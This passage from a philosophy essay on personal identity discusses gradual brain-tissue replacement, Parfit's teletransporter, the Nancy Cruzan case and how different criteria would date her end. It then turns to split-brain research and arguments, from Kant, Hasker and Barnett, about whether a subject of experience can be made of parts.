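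A brain-based criterion of identity therefore has to use a chain of continuity between successive stages of the brain. This allows the same brain to survive the loss of all its original tissue if the loss is slow enough, but the criterion must then specify how large one step can be. Replacing 5% at a time seems harmless, while replacing everything at once seems to destroy the brain and make a new one. It is hard to believe that there is a precise percentage in between at which the person who wakes up would be a stranger instead of the patient. Parfit thought there was no such percentage. He held that in the middle of the range, the question of who wakes up has no answer, and that someone who knew what had happened to every cell would know everything there was to know.

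Continuity of brain tissue does not guarantee continuity of memory either. New tissue holds no memories when it arrives. If it never acquired any from the old tissue, the woman would gradually forget her life, yet on McMahan's criterion she might survive every operation. McMahan notes that his account may need refining for cases, which he describes as science fiction, in which surgeons graft tissue from one brain to another.

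#### Hébert's proposal

The neuroscientist Jean Hébert wants to defeat ageing by replacing the brain gradually. In *Progressive brain tissue replacement and engineering replacement tissue to reverse damage* (2023), Hébert estimated that surgeons could replace a whole brain in six to ten operations over about twenty years. If each of ten operations replaced a different tenth of the brain, 90% would stay in place each time, but none of the original would be left at the end. The patient would have survived with a young brain if survival requires only a chain of overlaps, but not if it requires direct overlap between the original brain and the final one.

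Hébert believes that a patient's identity could pass from old brain tissue to new. Brains shrink with age, which leaves room for surgeons to begin by adding new tissue to the neocortex, the part he wants to replace first. They would then use light to silence a small area of old tissue, working slowly outwards from a single point. As long as the patient kept using an ability that depended on that area, Hébert expects that other parts of the cortex would take it over. Once the old area was completely silent, surgeons could remove it, fill the space with new tissue and start again elsewhere.

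His main evidence comes from people with slow-growing, benign brain tumours. In some, the tumour has destroyed an area needed for language, yet neither they nor anyone else has noticed a change in their speech. When doctors look for the language area, they find that it has moved.

Such cases show that an ability can move, but not that particular memories can. Hébert's method moves only what the patient keeps using, and a patient who speaks every day might not think about her tenth birthday for years. If such memories did not move, she could finish the treatment talking fluently but having lost much of her past.

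The technique is also at an early stage. Hébert reported that human neurons grafted into the brains of adult mice sent fibres to distant areas and, when placed in the visual cortex, began to respond to light. But the grafts did not form the normal layers of the cortex. His laboratory had not yet made one of the cell types it needed, and the method for silencing old tissue was still only a proposal.

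According to the profile *Preventing the brain from aging*, Hébert believes that keeping someone's brain alive in a vat would preserve that person. He therefore seems to think that a person goes where her brain goes, and also that she could outlive every part of it. Both can be true only if a brain can remain the same brain while surgeons replace all its tissue. Hébert thinks the self continues because memories and functions do, which is closer to a purely psychological criterion.

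In 2024 MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* reported that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, had hired Hébert. The programme he manages there, Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT), aims more modestly to restore abilities lost to brain damage, according to HHS's *ARPA-H Launches Program to Restore Brain Function and Return Patients to Independence* (2025). The company Sophrosyne Biosciences leads the research, which is due to last five years, according to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*. The team will grow grafts from adult cells that scientists have returned to a stem-cell state. ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy* adds that the team will start with strokes that have damaged a small area of the motor cortex.

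Such a graft would fill a gap where tissue had already died, so the patient would keep all the living brain tissue she had before the operation. She would survive on every criterion discussed here. FRONT would raise a question about identity only if surgeons later used the same technique to replace working tissue.

### The teletransporter

Hébert's patient would at least have a series of overlapping brains. Parfit imagined a machine, the teletransporter, that would remove even this overlap. He enters a booth on Earth and presses a button. The machine records the exact state of all his cells, destroys his body and sends the information to Mars by radio. There, another machine uses new matter to build a perfect copy, who wakes up seeming to remember pressing the button. Some people think this would be a very fast way to travel, while others think Parfit would die and a replica would take his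 place.

On a purely psychological criterion, Parfit wakes up on Mars, but on McMahan's criterion the replica is a new mind, just as there would be a new mind if surgeons replaced someone's hemispheres with perfect duplicates. Parfit said that the replica would not be him on his own criterion either, because it would not have his brain. But his three clauses, read strictly, do not give that result. The replica is uniquely psychologically continuous with Parfit, so the second clause does not rule it out, and the case falls under the third, on which the question of whether the replica is Parfit has no answer. To rule the replica out, Parfit needed to say that a person cannot survive without enough of the same brain, whatever else continues.

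He did not think this mattered much, because he believed that being destroyed and replicated would be about as good as ordinary survival. In another version of the story, the scanner leaves the original unharmed, and Parfit can talk to his replica on Mars. Hardly anyone would say that the replica is Parfit while the man who pressed the button is still standing in the booth. This supports the view that a perfect copy is only a copy. Defenders of the psychological criterion answer that the copy fails to be Parfit only because there is another candidate, as in fission.

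Nagel imagined a society in which everyone over thirty steps into such a machine once a year and comes out as a replica whose body has not aged. He thought its members could reasonably believe they survived each time, because for them a person would be a series of bodies. But he thought the machine would still kill us, because our mental lives are kept going by a brain rather than by a series of machines.

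*You Survive Teletransportation* defends the opposite view. It argues that there is no relevant difference between teletransportation and ordinary survival, so anyone who survives an ordinary day would survive the machine. An ordinary brain replaces most of its molecules, so new matter alone cannot be fatal. But each new molecule in that brain joins a living cell that is already working, whereas the machine on Mars starts with no cell. The two sides disagree about whether this difference is relevant. The paper adds that its argument may show that we have little selfish reason to care about surviving.

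Philosophers are divided over whether a person survives teletransportation. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that about 40% of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards death, and about 35% survival. The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided. In the 2009 survey, according to the blog post *Who Are You?*, 36.1% chose survival and 31.1% death. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* notes that the main figures for the two years come from different populations, so the difference does not show that philosophers' views have shifted towards death.

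The survey suggests that nobody should rest a theory on the claim that the answer is obvious. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* mentions that someone might conclude from the disagreement that imaginary cases are a poor way to collect people's judgements, or that there is no fact about personal identity for those judgements to get right. Neither conclusion follows from the survey results alone, since philosophers also disagree about many questions that have answers.

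### When did Nancy Cruzan cease to exist?

Nancy Cruzan was 25 when she crashed her car in January 1983. Paramedics restarted her heart and breathing, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Her brain stem still kept her breathing. Her parents sought permission to remove her feeding tube, and in June 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. After new witnesses came forward, a Missouri judge allowed the tube's removal, and she died on 26 December 1990. Her gravestone bears both that date and the date of the crash.

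| Criterion | When she ceased to exist |
|---|---|
| Purely psychological | 1983 |
| Parfit's | 1983, if what was left of her brain was not "enough" |
| McMahan's | 1983, if her hemispheres had lost even the basic capacity for consciousness |
| Nagel's | 1983 if only her cerebrum had sustained her mental life; 1990 if her brain stem still sustained some of it |
| Death of the whole brain | 1990 |
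| Animalism | 1990, or later if an animal continues to exist as a corpse |

People who agreed about the condition of every cell in Cruzan's brain could still give different dates if they disagreed about which cells mattered and what those cells had to be able to do. Under some criteria, though, the date also depends on facts about the brain. If Hermida is right that basic feeling arises in the brain stem, Cruzan may have been able to feel something until 1990. McMahan thinks it very unlikely that a brain stem alone could support consciousness, but accepts that if it did, the same mind could survive in a vegetative state.

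In many countries, the legal criterion for death is the death of the whole brain. McMahan calls this an unstable compromise between the idea that a person is gone when she can never be conscious again and the idea that an organism dies when it stops working as a whole. The first idea gives no reason to wait for the brain stem to die, while anyone who accepts the second must explain how doctors have sustained the bodies of pregnant women for months after whole-brain death, until they could deliver the babies. McMahan finds it implausible that a corpse could sustain a pregnancy. He concludes that the death of the person and the death of the organism are two different deaths, and that no single criterion can cover both.

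McMahan's criterion also makes the first death depend on where the damage is. Karen Ann Quinlan spent ten years in a vegetative state before she died in 1985. In 1994, pathologists reported that the worst damage to her brain was in the thalamus and that much of her cortex had survived. If her thalamus had only supported her consciousness, as the reticular formation does, and enough of her cortex could still have produced it with the right help, then by his criterion she continued to exist until 1985. An observer at her bedside could not have seen this difference between her and Nancy Cruzan.

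## How many minds does a split brain have?

Nobody has performed the operation in Parfit's fission story, but since about 1940 surgeons have separated the hemispheres of some patients' brains. They cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two sides, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Both hemispheres stay in the skull, connected to the same brain stem and body. The patient still leads one life, but in certain experiments behaves as if two people were seeing and acting separately.

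People argued about this operation long before anyone performed it. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, writes that some nineteenth-century opponents of materialism thought the mind could not be the brain, because the brain is double and the mind is single. Most materialists replied that the corpus callosum makes the brain single too. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting it would turn one soul into two, as cutting some worms produces two worms. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, expected his consciousness to stay whole. He asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill, but Sherrington never did.

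### The operation and the classic experiments

The first results seemed to favour McDougall. The surgeon William van Wagenen operated on more than two dozen people with epilepsy, and the neurologist who examined them, Andrew Akelaitis, found very little wrong. Schechter thinks van Wagenen probably left some of the fibres intact. Akelaitis also used ordinary clinical tests, which let both hemispheres receive the same information.

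Roger Sperry and his student Ronald Myers found a better method in the 1950s, working with cats and monkeys. Myers cut the corpus callosum and also the optic chiasm, where some of the fibres from each eye cross to the other side. Each eye then sent signals to only one hemisphere. An animal could learn to choose Os over Xs with one eye open and the reverse with the other eye, without the two lessons interfering.

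In 1962 Bill Jenkins became the first patient in about twenty years to have the operation. Afterwards a psychologist asked him to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern, and he scored zero using both hands. Joseph Bogen, a young neurosurgeon, and Michael Gazzaniga, Sperry's student, suggested that he try one hand at a time. With his left hand alone he did the task quickly. The psychologist, who was testing Jenkins as a whole person, objected that people were supposed to use both hands, but using only the left hand let Bogen and Gazzaniga test his right hemisphere.

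To show a picture to only one hemisphere, experimenters ask the patient to look at a point on a screen and flash the picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. A picture to the left of the point goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Covering one eye would not work, because surgeons treating epilepsy do not cut the optic chiasm, so each eye still sends signals to both hemispheres. Each hemisphere also has most of the control over the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere produces speech.

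In a test Sperry described in 1968, a dollar sign appears on the left of the screen and a question mark on the right. When the experimenter asks what was there, the patient says he saw a question mark and nothing on the left. He then closes his eyes and uses his left hand to draw what he saw, and he draws a dollar sign. With his eyes still closed, he says he has drawn a question mark. When he looks at the paper, he corrects himself but cannot explain why he drew a dollar sign.

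Other tests suggest an exchange between two parties. A patient named Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and had no idea why. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe another experiment in which Joe tried to guess aloud a number flashed on his left, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether to guess higher or lower. He eventually said the right number. They add that Joe may have known the number all along and needed the game only to find the word for it.

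Outside the laboratory, the same patients are hard to tell from anyone else. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* notes that they keep their IQ and their usual sense of self, and do not report a smaller field of vision. Some complain about the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt while the right hand is buttoning it, or take things they do not want from a supermarket shelf.

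A patient's statement that he feels unchanged is weaker evidence than it seems, because his left hemisphere usually produces it. A second mind in the right hemisphere could not contradict him aloud, but it could make itself known through the left hand. De Haan and colleagues think it unlikely that such a mind would have failed to do so over the years.

### Nagel's five interpretations

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, set out five ways to count the minds in a split-brain patient and rejected them all:

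1. *The patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere responds without any consciousness.* Nagel thought that what the right hemisphere does is too intelligent for this. It can follow instructions, recognise objects and direct a drawing. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, summarises a further objection: if the left hemisphere stopped working and the patient could still do all this, nobody would deny that he was conscious.
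2. *The patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere has scattered conscious experiences that do not belong to any mind.* But the experiences on the right do not seem scattered. What the patient sees on the left guides what his left hand looks for, remembers and picks out, and experiences connected in that way are what people normally call a mind.
3. *The patient has two minds, only one of which can talk.* This fits the experiments, but in everyday life the patient walks, cooks and holds conversations with no sign that two minds are having to cooperate.
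4. *The patient has one mind, drawing on both hemispheres, whose contents are poorly integrated.* In the experiments, this mind would have to attend to two tasks at once without being able to compare them. Nagel could not imagine what it would be like to be such a mind.
5. *The patient normally has one mind, which splits into two during the experiments.* Nothing happens to the patient's brain in the laboratory that could create a second mind. The surgeon cut the fibres long before.

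Nagel concluded that split-brain patients do not have any whole number of minds. De Haan and colleagues mention the idea of one and a half first-person perspectives in this connection, but Nagel's point was that minds of this kind cannot be counted. He suspected that a normal person's unity is also only a high degree of cooperation between parts of a brain, whereas people assume that a normal person is a perfect example of a single mind and that split-brain patients must have either one such mind or two. He also suspected that the ordinary idea of a single person might one day seem quaint.

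His objections are not equally strong. The difficulty of imagining a mind with poorly integrated contents does not make such a mind impossible, since people also fail to imagine how a bat experiences echoes. The everyday behaviour of split-brain patients is not strong evidence against two minds either. Patients normally move their eyes and heads, so both hemispheres soon receive nearly the same information about their surroundings. Two minds that shared this information, a body and a past would rarely have reason to disagree.

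### Two minds in everyone?

Sperry accepted that his patients had two minds, each with its own perceptions, memories and will. The philosopher Roland Puccetti went further in 1973 and argued that everyone has two. People can lose either hemisphere and still be conscious, so each hemisphere is enough for a mind. Cutting fibres only removes connections, so it can hardly create a new mind. Puccetti therefore concluded that both minds must have been there before the surgery, so closely coordinated that neither suspected the other was there. The English physician Arthur Wigan had reached a similar conclusion in 1844, partly from reports of people who managed well after losing almost a whole hemisphere.

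Philosophers have also used the same reasoning to argue that split-brain patients may have only one mind. If patients had two minds after surgery, they would have had two before it, and nobody believes that healthy people have two minds. De Haan and colleagues report this argument as a reason to doubt that consciousness splits.

Both arguments assume that cutting cannot make two minds out of one. Johnston's puzzle about the person in the vat raises the same doubt about whether removing tissue can make a person. But a country can become two when a border closes, without having been two all along. If a mind is a system whose parts constantly exchange information, one such system existed before the operation, and stopping the exchange could leave two. Each hemisphere could support a mind alone, but this does not show that it was doing so before the operation.

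### One mind that switches sides

The philosopher Tim Bayne proposed that a split-brain patient has a single consciousness that switches between the hemispheres. On this view, the patient is conscious of what his left hemisphere has received when he says "question mark", and his consciousness has switched to the right hemisphere when his left hand draws the dollar sign. He does not notice the switch, because neither hemisphere has a record of what the other was conscious of.

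Some support for this view comes from experiments in which Sperry and his colleagues joined the left half of one face to the right half of another. When patients had to name the face, they usually named the one whose half was on the right. When they had to find the same face among several pictures, they usually chose the one whose half was on the left, whichever hand they pointed with. In each task, one hemisphere seemed to control the response without any contribution from the other.

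Two other experiments are harder for Bayne to explain. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which patients watched two different sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, and could remember either of them. People with intact brains could not remember both. In another study, patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was divided between the two sides of their vision, but dividing it did not help other people. Both hemispheres were evidently working at once. Bayne can answer that only one of them was working *consciously*, since much of what a healthy brain does is unconscious too. But then he needs a reason to call the other hemisphere's search unconscious, other than wanting to count one mind.

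Others argue that the patient has a single mind, without any switching. They suggest that the patient sees the dollar sign and the question mark together but cannot use both in the same answer. Something a little like this happens when healthy people follow several moving dots. Each hemisphere tracks the dots on its own side independently, yet people seem to see all the dots at once. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* disagrees with this view, arguing that some patients, if they are single subjects at all, have experiences that are not joined even in this sense. The comparison with the dots is also imperfect, because a healthy person can say that there were dots on both sides, whereas Sperry's patient said there was nothing on the left.

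### Schechter's two minds in one person

Elizabeth Schechter thinks the split brain is puzzling because three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. A split-brain patient has two minds.
2. A split-brain patient is one person.
3. Each person has exactly one mind.

Most philosophers have rejected one of the first two claims. Schechter instead rejects the third, but only for split-brain patients. She calls the two thinkers in each patient R and L, after the right and left hemispheres.

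Schechter bases her argument for two thinkers on how the mental states of R and L affect each other. In one mind, a perception can directly influence a belief or a decision. In Sperry's experiment, L learned what R had seen on the screen only by looking at the drawing on the paper, just as the experimenter did. She accepts that some more direct influences remain through structures beneath the cortex, such as those involved in emotion, but she thinks they are too limited to make R and L one thinker.

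Schechter thinks R and L are nevertheless parts of one person, because of how they think about themselves. Neither recognises the other as someone else or can distinguish itself from the other. Each uses "I" for the whole human being and regards what the body does as its own action. In her view, persons must be able to recognise themselves as one among others, make promises and answer for what they do, and R and L can do this only together. If the patient promises to visit a friend, the friend has one promise from one person, and R and L will each believe they made it.

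Schechter's view explains why the patient's family is right to treat him as one person even if Sperry was right about the experiments. But on this view, two thinkers count as one person partly because they cannot tell themselves apart, and someone could object that this is a fact about what they know, not about how many people they are. If R learned about L and began to resent him, the view seems to imply that one person might become two without any change in the connections between the hemispheres.

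Schechter thinks at least four of the best-studied split-brain patients have two minds. She thinks another, known as N.G., probably does not, because N.G.'s hemispheres have always seemed less independent.

### Partial unity

Such differences between patients might lead us to say that minds can be partly separate. Suppose a split-brain patient feels a key in her left hand, sees a cup on her right and hears a loud bang, all at the same moment. The feeling of the key and the sound of the bang might be parts of one experience, and so might the sight of the cup and the sound of the bang, even though the feeling of the key and the sight of the cup are not. The philosopher Michael Lockwood argued that minds can overlap in this way, which is now called partial unity.

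If a split-brain patient's consciousness can be only partly unified, then "experienced together with" is not a transitive relation, although identity is. The patient would have neither one complete set of experiences nor two separate ones, so, as Nagel thought, asking for a whole number of minds would be a mistake.

The usual objection is that nobody can imagine having partly unified experiences. Anyone who tries imagines either all three experiences together or two separate pairs. That may be because people imagine experiences from a single point of view, which a partly unified patient would not have. A more serious difficulty is distinguishing one shared experience of the bang from two experiences that are exactly alike, since both would lead to the same behaviour. If hearing the bang depended on neural activity in one place that influenced both hemispheres, a neuroscientist might have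 some reason to count one experience, but only if experiences can be counted by counting neural events.

Schechter objects that "partial unity" makes the patient sound like one disorganised mind. Perception, memory and action are well organised within each hemisphere, so she thinks it more accurate to describe two unified minds with some connections between them.

### Responding with either hand

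The philosophers all assumed that a patient can name only what appears on the right, and that only the left hand can respond to what appears on the left. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) tested this in two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely severed. The patients had to detect shapes and pictures, point to where these had appeared, match their orientation and identify them. The researchers varied which side the images appeared on and whether the patients answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words.

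As in earlier studies, the patients could not say whether pictures on opposite sides of their field of vision were the same. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in it, and did much better than chance at saying where and what it was, however they responded. The side on which a picture appeared affected their accuracy. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and better at matching pictures to words on the right, but it made no difference which hand he used or whether he spoke, including when he was confident of his answer. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

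Volz and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga, offered three other explanations:

- *Cross-cueing.* One hemisphere may pass information to the other through the body. In one early case, a patient traced the letters of a word on the back of his right hand with a finger of his left. After years of practice, tiny movements of the eyes or face might be enough. A patient known as L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".
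- *Routes beneath the cortex.* The operation leaves connections in the midbrain intact, and these may carry rough information about where something is.
- *Control of the hand on the same side.* Each hemisphere has some control over both arms. When the word "hot" appeared on one side and "dog" on the other, a patient's left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Each hemisphere seems to have added its own drawing, and the patient never drew a hot dog.

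Pinto's team replied that patients would have little reason to develop elaborate signals, because moving their eyes already gives both hemispheres what they need. They also thought that cross-cueing could convey about one yes-or-no answer at a time, too little for most of their tasks. They added that patients had indicated locations equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues pointed out that the team had not reported response times for spoken answers, where delays had revealed L.B.'s counting.

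The two sides also disagree about what unified responses would show. According to *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (Schechter and Bayne, 2021), Pinto's team infers that the patient is a single agent and therefore has a unified consciousness. But two agents who shared information well enough could also give the right answer with either hand.

Pinto, Volz, Schechter, Bayne and others from both sides of this dispute took part in the 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues. They agreed that patients can detect and locate things anywhere in their field of vision. Patients in the early experiments who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not tell what was there. Most patients can also judge whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, though they usually cannot compare shapes or objects across the two sides. The reviewers agreed that the evidence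 was not enough to show whether consciousness itself divides.

One proposed experiment would ask a patient to choose silently among four options, each paired with a different activity, and to imagine the activity that goes with the choice. A scanner might then reveal what each hemisphere had chosen. If the choices regularly differed, it would be hard to believe that one mind had made both. Matching choices would be less informative, because two hemispheres that had shared a life might well have the same preferences.

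### Automatic and deliberate comparison

One of Pinto's patients, D.D.C., could report what was on either side but could not compare the two sides. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues tried to find out why. They first showed him two shapes at once for about an eighth of a second and asked whether the shapes were the same. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, but not when they were on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the opposite-side trials and only 21% of the same-side trials. He also said that the opposite-side trials were easier.

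In a second experiment, D.D.C. saw a square or a circle, and then a question mark or an X. He had to name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark, and answer "X" if he saw an X. He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two displays were on opposite sides and on 74.2% when they were on the same side, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had destroyed a fast, automatic way of combining the two sides but left a slower, deliberate one, and that the conscious mind remains whole.

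The 80.8% includes trials in which D.D.C. could ignore the first display and answer "X". On the question-mark trials alone, he was right 68.7% of the time when the displays were on opposite sides, and someone who recognised the question mark and then guessed between the two shapes would be right half the time. Very little information also had to cross between the hemispheres. His speaking hemisphere needed to learn only whether a shape on the left was a square or a circle, or whether a second display on the left was a question mark or an X. Either is a single yes-or-no answer, about as much as the team thought cross-cueing could carry. But they doubt that D.D.C. was cueing himself, because he would probably have noticed such a deliberate strategy and no patient had mentioned one to them.

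### One centimetre of fibres

Surgeons now rarely cut the whole corpus callosum in adults, but those at the Bethel epilepsy centre in Bielefeld, Germany, still do. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes one operation there in which an artery became congested and the surgeon had to stop early. He left about a centimetre of fibres uncut in the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. Neuroscientists thought the splenium mainly carried visual information, so they expected that the patient, known as BT, could combine the two sides of his vision but could not transfer touch from one hand to the other.

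In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared BT with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In one task, the patients looked straight ahead and said how many fingers an experimenter was holding up on one side. In another, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. The patients also named objects they could feel but not see. The table shows how many answers were correct. In each pair, the first score is for trials that needed only one hemisphere, and the second is for trials in which information had to cross between hemispheres.

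| Patient | Corpus callosum | Fingers counted (right side; left side) | Touch located (same hand; other hand) | Objects named (right hand; left hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 4 of 4; 4 of 4 | 10 of 10; 10 of 10 | 5 of 5; 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 4 of 5; 2 of 5 | 7 of 8; 3 of 8 | 5 of 5; 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 3 of 3; 0 of 3 | 26 of 26; 4 of 30 | 6 of 6; 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Fully cut | Not tested | 3 of 4; 0 of 3 | 4 of 5; 1 of 5 |

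TJ tried to name only one object by touch with her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing there. Yet when the experimenter touched that hand, TJ could point to the spot with her left thumb. She also failed to arrange blocks into patterns with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, but then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left.

Many of these scores rest on only a few trials, and BT is a single case. But he did well on every task, and the other patients failed mostly on trials in which information had to cross between the hemispheres. All four still had their connections beneath the cortex, so those connections alone were not enough to give the other three patients the abilities BT had.

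In October 2025, Santander, Bekir and colleagues reported brain scans that fitted this pattern in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. They studied four adults with a complete cut and two with a partial one, according to PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. In those with a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres had largely stopped rising and falling together. In those with a partial cut, including BT, the usual networks still extended across both hemispheres.

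The researchers suspect that BT's brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibres during the six years between his operation and the tests. Some earlier patients with only the splenium intact had lost particular abilities, but doctors had tested them within months of surgery. Nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so it is also possible that he never had any symptoms.

Bekir and colleagues take their results as evidence against Pinto's finding that patients respond equally well with either hand. Time since surgery may partly explain the difference between the studies. Bekir's three patients with a complete cut had surgery between six months and three years earlier, whereas Pinto's had theirs many years earlier and so had longer to develop other ways of passing information between the hemispheres. The tasks also differed, so neither study refutes the other.

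### From connections to subjects

These findings support a reductive account of one kind of unity. A patient can name what is in her left hand only if signals can travel from one hemisphere to the other, and a surgeon can remove that ability by cutting a few more fibres. The loss of ability is not proportional to the loss of fibres, since BT lost most of his corpus callosum and apparently none of these abilities. This kind of unity also doesn't require a corpus callosum in particular. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* describes eight adults who were born without one but whose brain networks still extended normally across both hemispheres.

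The two hemispheres can show coordinated activity without communicating. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of whom had a complete cut, at rest and while watching films. During the films, activity in the two hemispheres became more closely synchronised in many areas, presumably because both received the same sights and sounds. Synchrony alone does not show that the hemispheres share a mind, since two strangers watching the same film may also laugh at the same moment.

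Behaviour has the same limitation. If BT had failed every test, Bayne could still have said that one consciousness was switching between BT's hemispheres. BT passed them all, but Puccetti could say that two minds were cooperating through a centimetre of fibres, as he thought two minds do in everyone else through a whole corpus callosum. Both could accept every score in the table and still disagree about which physical connections make two streams of neural activity the experience of one subject. They cannot settle that from the scores unless they already have a theory of what a subject is.

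## Can many neurons make one subject of experience?

Cutting the corpus callosum stops a patient from combining certain pieces of information in one answer. It is harder to say whether the surgery also divides the patient's experiences, because that depends on what it means for experiences to be unified.

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, call this kind of togetherness phenomenal unity. Two experiences are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have both together. Suppose a woman is reading a red book while her shoulder aches. There is something it is like for her to see the book, something it is like to feel the ache, and something it is like to see the book while feeling the ache. If her neighbour had the ache instead, both kinds of experience would still exist, but nobody would have them together.

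Crick and Koch hoped synchronised firing would explain a different kind of unity, which neuroscientists call "binding", where the woman sees the book's colour and shape as belonging to one object. But she also experiences the ache and the birdsong together, though they do not seem to belong to any one object. Explaining how the brain combines colour and shape would not explain this.

Phenomenal unity also differs from the ability to use two pieces of information together. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. When a tone then signaled which row to report, they got 3.3 of its four letters right on average. When they had to report all twelve letters, they got only 4.5 right. They could apparently have reported any one row, but not all three. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to think that the viewers' experience of the letters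 was divided too, and suggest that a split-brain patient's experience might likewise be whole.

The philosopher William Hasker disagrees, in a chapter of Koons and Bealer's *The Waning of Materialism* (2010). Sperling's volunteers forgot the letters before they could process them all. But a split-brain patient who sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right can say "ring" and point to a key with the left hand, without knowing what kind of ring it was. Both words guide what the patient does, so limited capacity does not explain the failure to combine them. Sperling's experiment is therefore a poor model for the split brain, though this does not show that the patient's experience has divided.

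Bayne has since proposed that experiences are unified when they are parts of one larger experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), Christopher Hill has looked inward for such an all-inclusive experience and cannot find one. Being parts of one thing is also not enough for unity. If any two things make up a larger thing, then one person's hearing and another's sense of smell do too, but nobody has both together. Perhaps two experiences are together only if a single subject has them, and some philosophers have concluded that this subject cannot be made of parts.

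### The words of a verse

Descartes argued that his mind was not material, because everything material has parts and he could not distinguish any in his mind. This argument is weak, because a mind can have parts that it does not notice.

Kant set out a better argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* in order to criticise it. If several people each think one word of a verse, none of them thinks the whole verse. If a thing made of parts thought the verse, each part would likewise have only part of the thought. So, on this argument, whatever thinks the whole verse must have no parts.

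Hasker applies the argument to the brain. Shortened a little, it runs:

1. A person is aware of her visual field as a unity, which means that a single subject experiences its various parts at once.
2. Only something that functions as a whole, and not as a system of parts, could do this.
3. The brain, like the rest of the body, is only a collection of organised physical parts, so it functions as a system of parts.
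4. Therefore the subject is not the brain or the body.
5. If the subject is neither of these, it is a non-physical mind or contains one.

Hasker points out that even a glance around a room takes in far more information than one neuron could encode. If the information is spread over many neurons, he asks, which physical thing is aware of all of it? He expects neuroscientists to solve the binding problem, which he calls an "engineering problem", but does not think the solution will answer this question.

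The obvious answer is that the brain is aware of the whole scene, although no neuron is. A string quartet can play a four-note chord even if each player plays only one note. A defender of the argument will say that playing a chord is not like hearing one. In the version Kant criticised, many things can jointly produce an outward effect, such as the movement of a body, but not a thought. The second premise therefore depends on the claim that experience is unlike anything else that parts can do together. Someone impressed by the explanatory gap may accept that claim, but then the argument relies mostly on the gap rather than on the unity of experience, since it is just as hard to see how neurons could produce a dull ache, which has very little in it to unify.

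The phrase "functions as a whole" is also ambiguous. If it means that the parts interact in a way that gives the whole abilities that no part has, then brains function as wholes, as Crick said when he called their behaviour emergent. If it means something stronger, Hasker needs to show that experience requires it. He expects materialists to reject the third premise and say that the brain is more than a system of parts, but on the weaker reading they can reject the second premise instead.

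Kant himself objected that nobody can prove a thought needs a simple thinker. A thought made up of many ideas has a collective unity, but as far as we can tell from the concepts alone, this unity could belong to many substances acting together as well as to a single simple one. Experience cannot prove the claim either, because it never shows that something *must* be so. Kant traced the mistake to the word "I", which refers to a thinker without mentioning any parts. But a simple representation can stand for something with parts, as a dot on a map can stand for a town.

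A subject with no parts would still see the book, hear the birds and feel the ache, and its lack of parts would not explain why it has these experiences together.

### Why a pair of people feels nothing

David Barnett, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, starts from an observation that hardly anyone would dispute. If two people pinch their arms at the same moment, each feels a pain, but the pair feels nothing. Barnett, in *You are Simple*, builds the following argument on this:

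1. It is impossible for a pair of people to be conscious itself.
2. Something explains why it is impossible.
3. If the explanation is not the number of parts, their relations, their nature, the lack of a structure or some combination of these, then it is that a pair is not simple.
4. No combination of those features explains it.
5. Therefore a conscious being must be simple.

Barnett defends the fourth premise by changing one feature at a time. Adding people makes no difference, he argues, since it is absurd to suppose that everyone alive could be in agony while humanity was in bliss. To test whether the relations between the people matter, he imagines scientists who shrink two people to the size of Paul McCartney's cerebral hemispheres, train them to exchange the signals the hemispheres would have exchanged, and put them in his skull. When someone pinches McCartney's arm, his head turns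 and the words "Stop that!" come out of his mouth. McCartney might still be conscious, but Barnett finds it no easier to believe that the pair is conscious.

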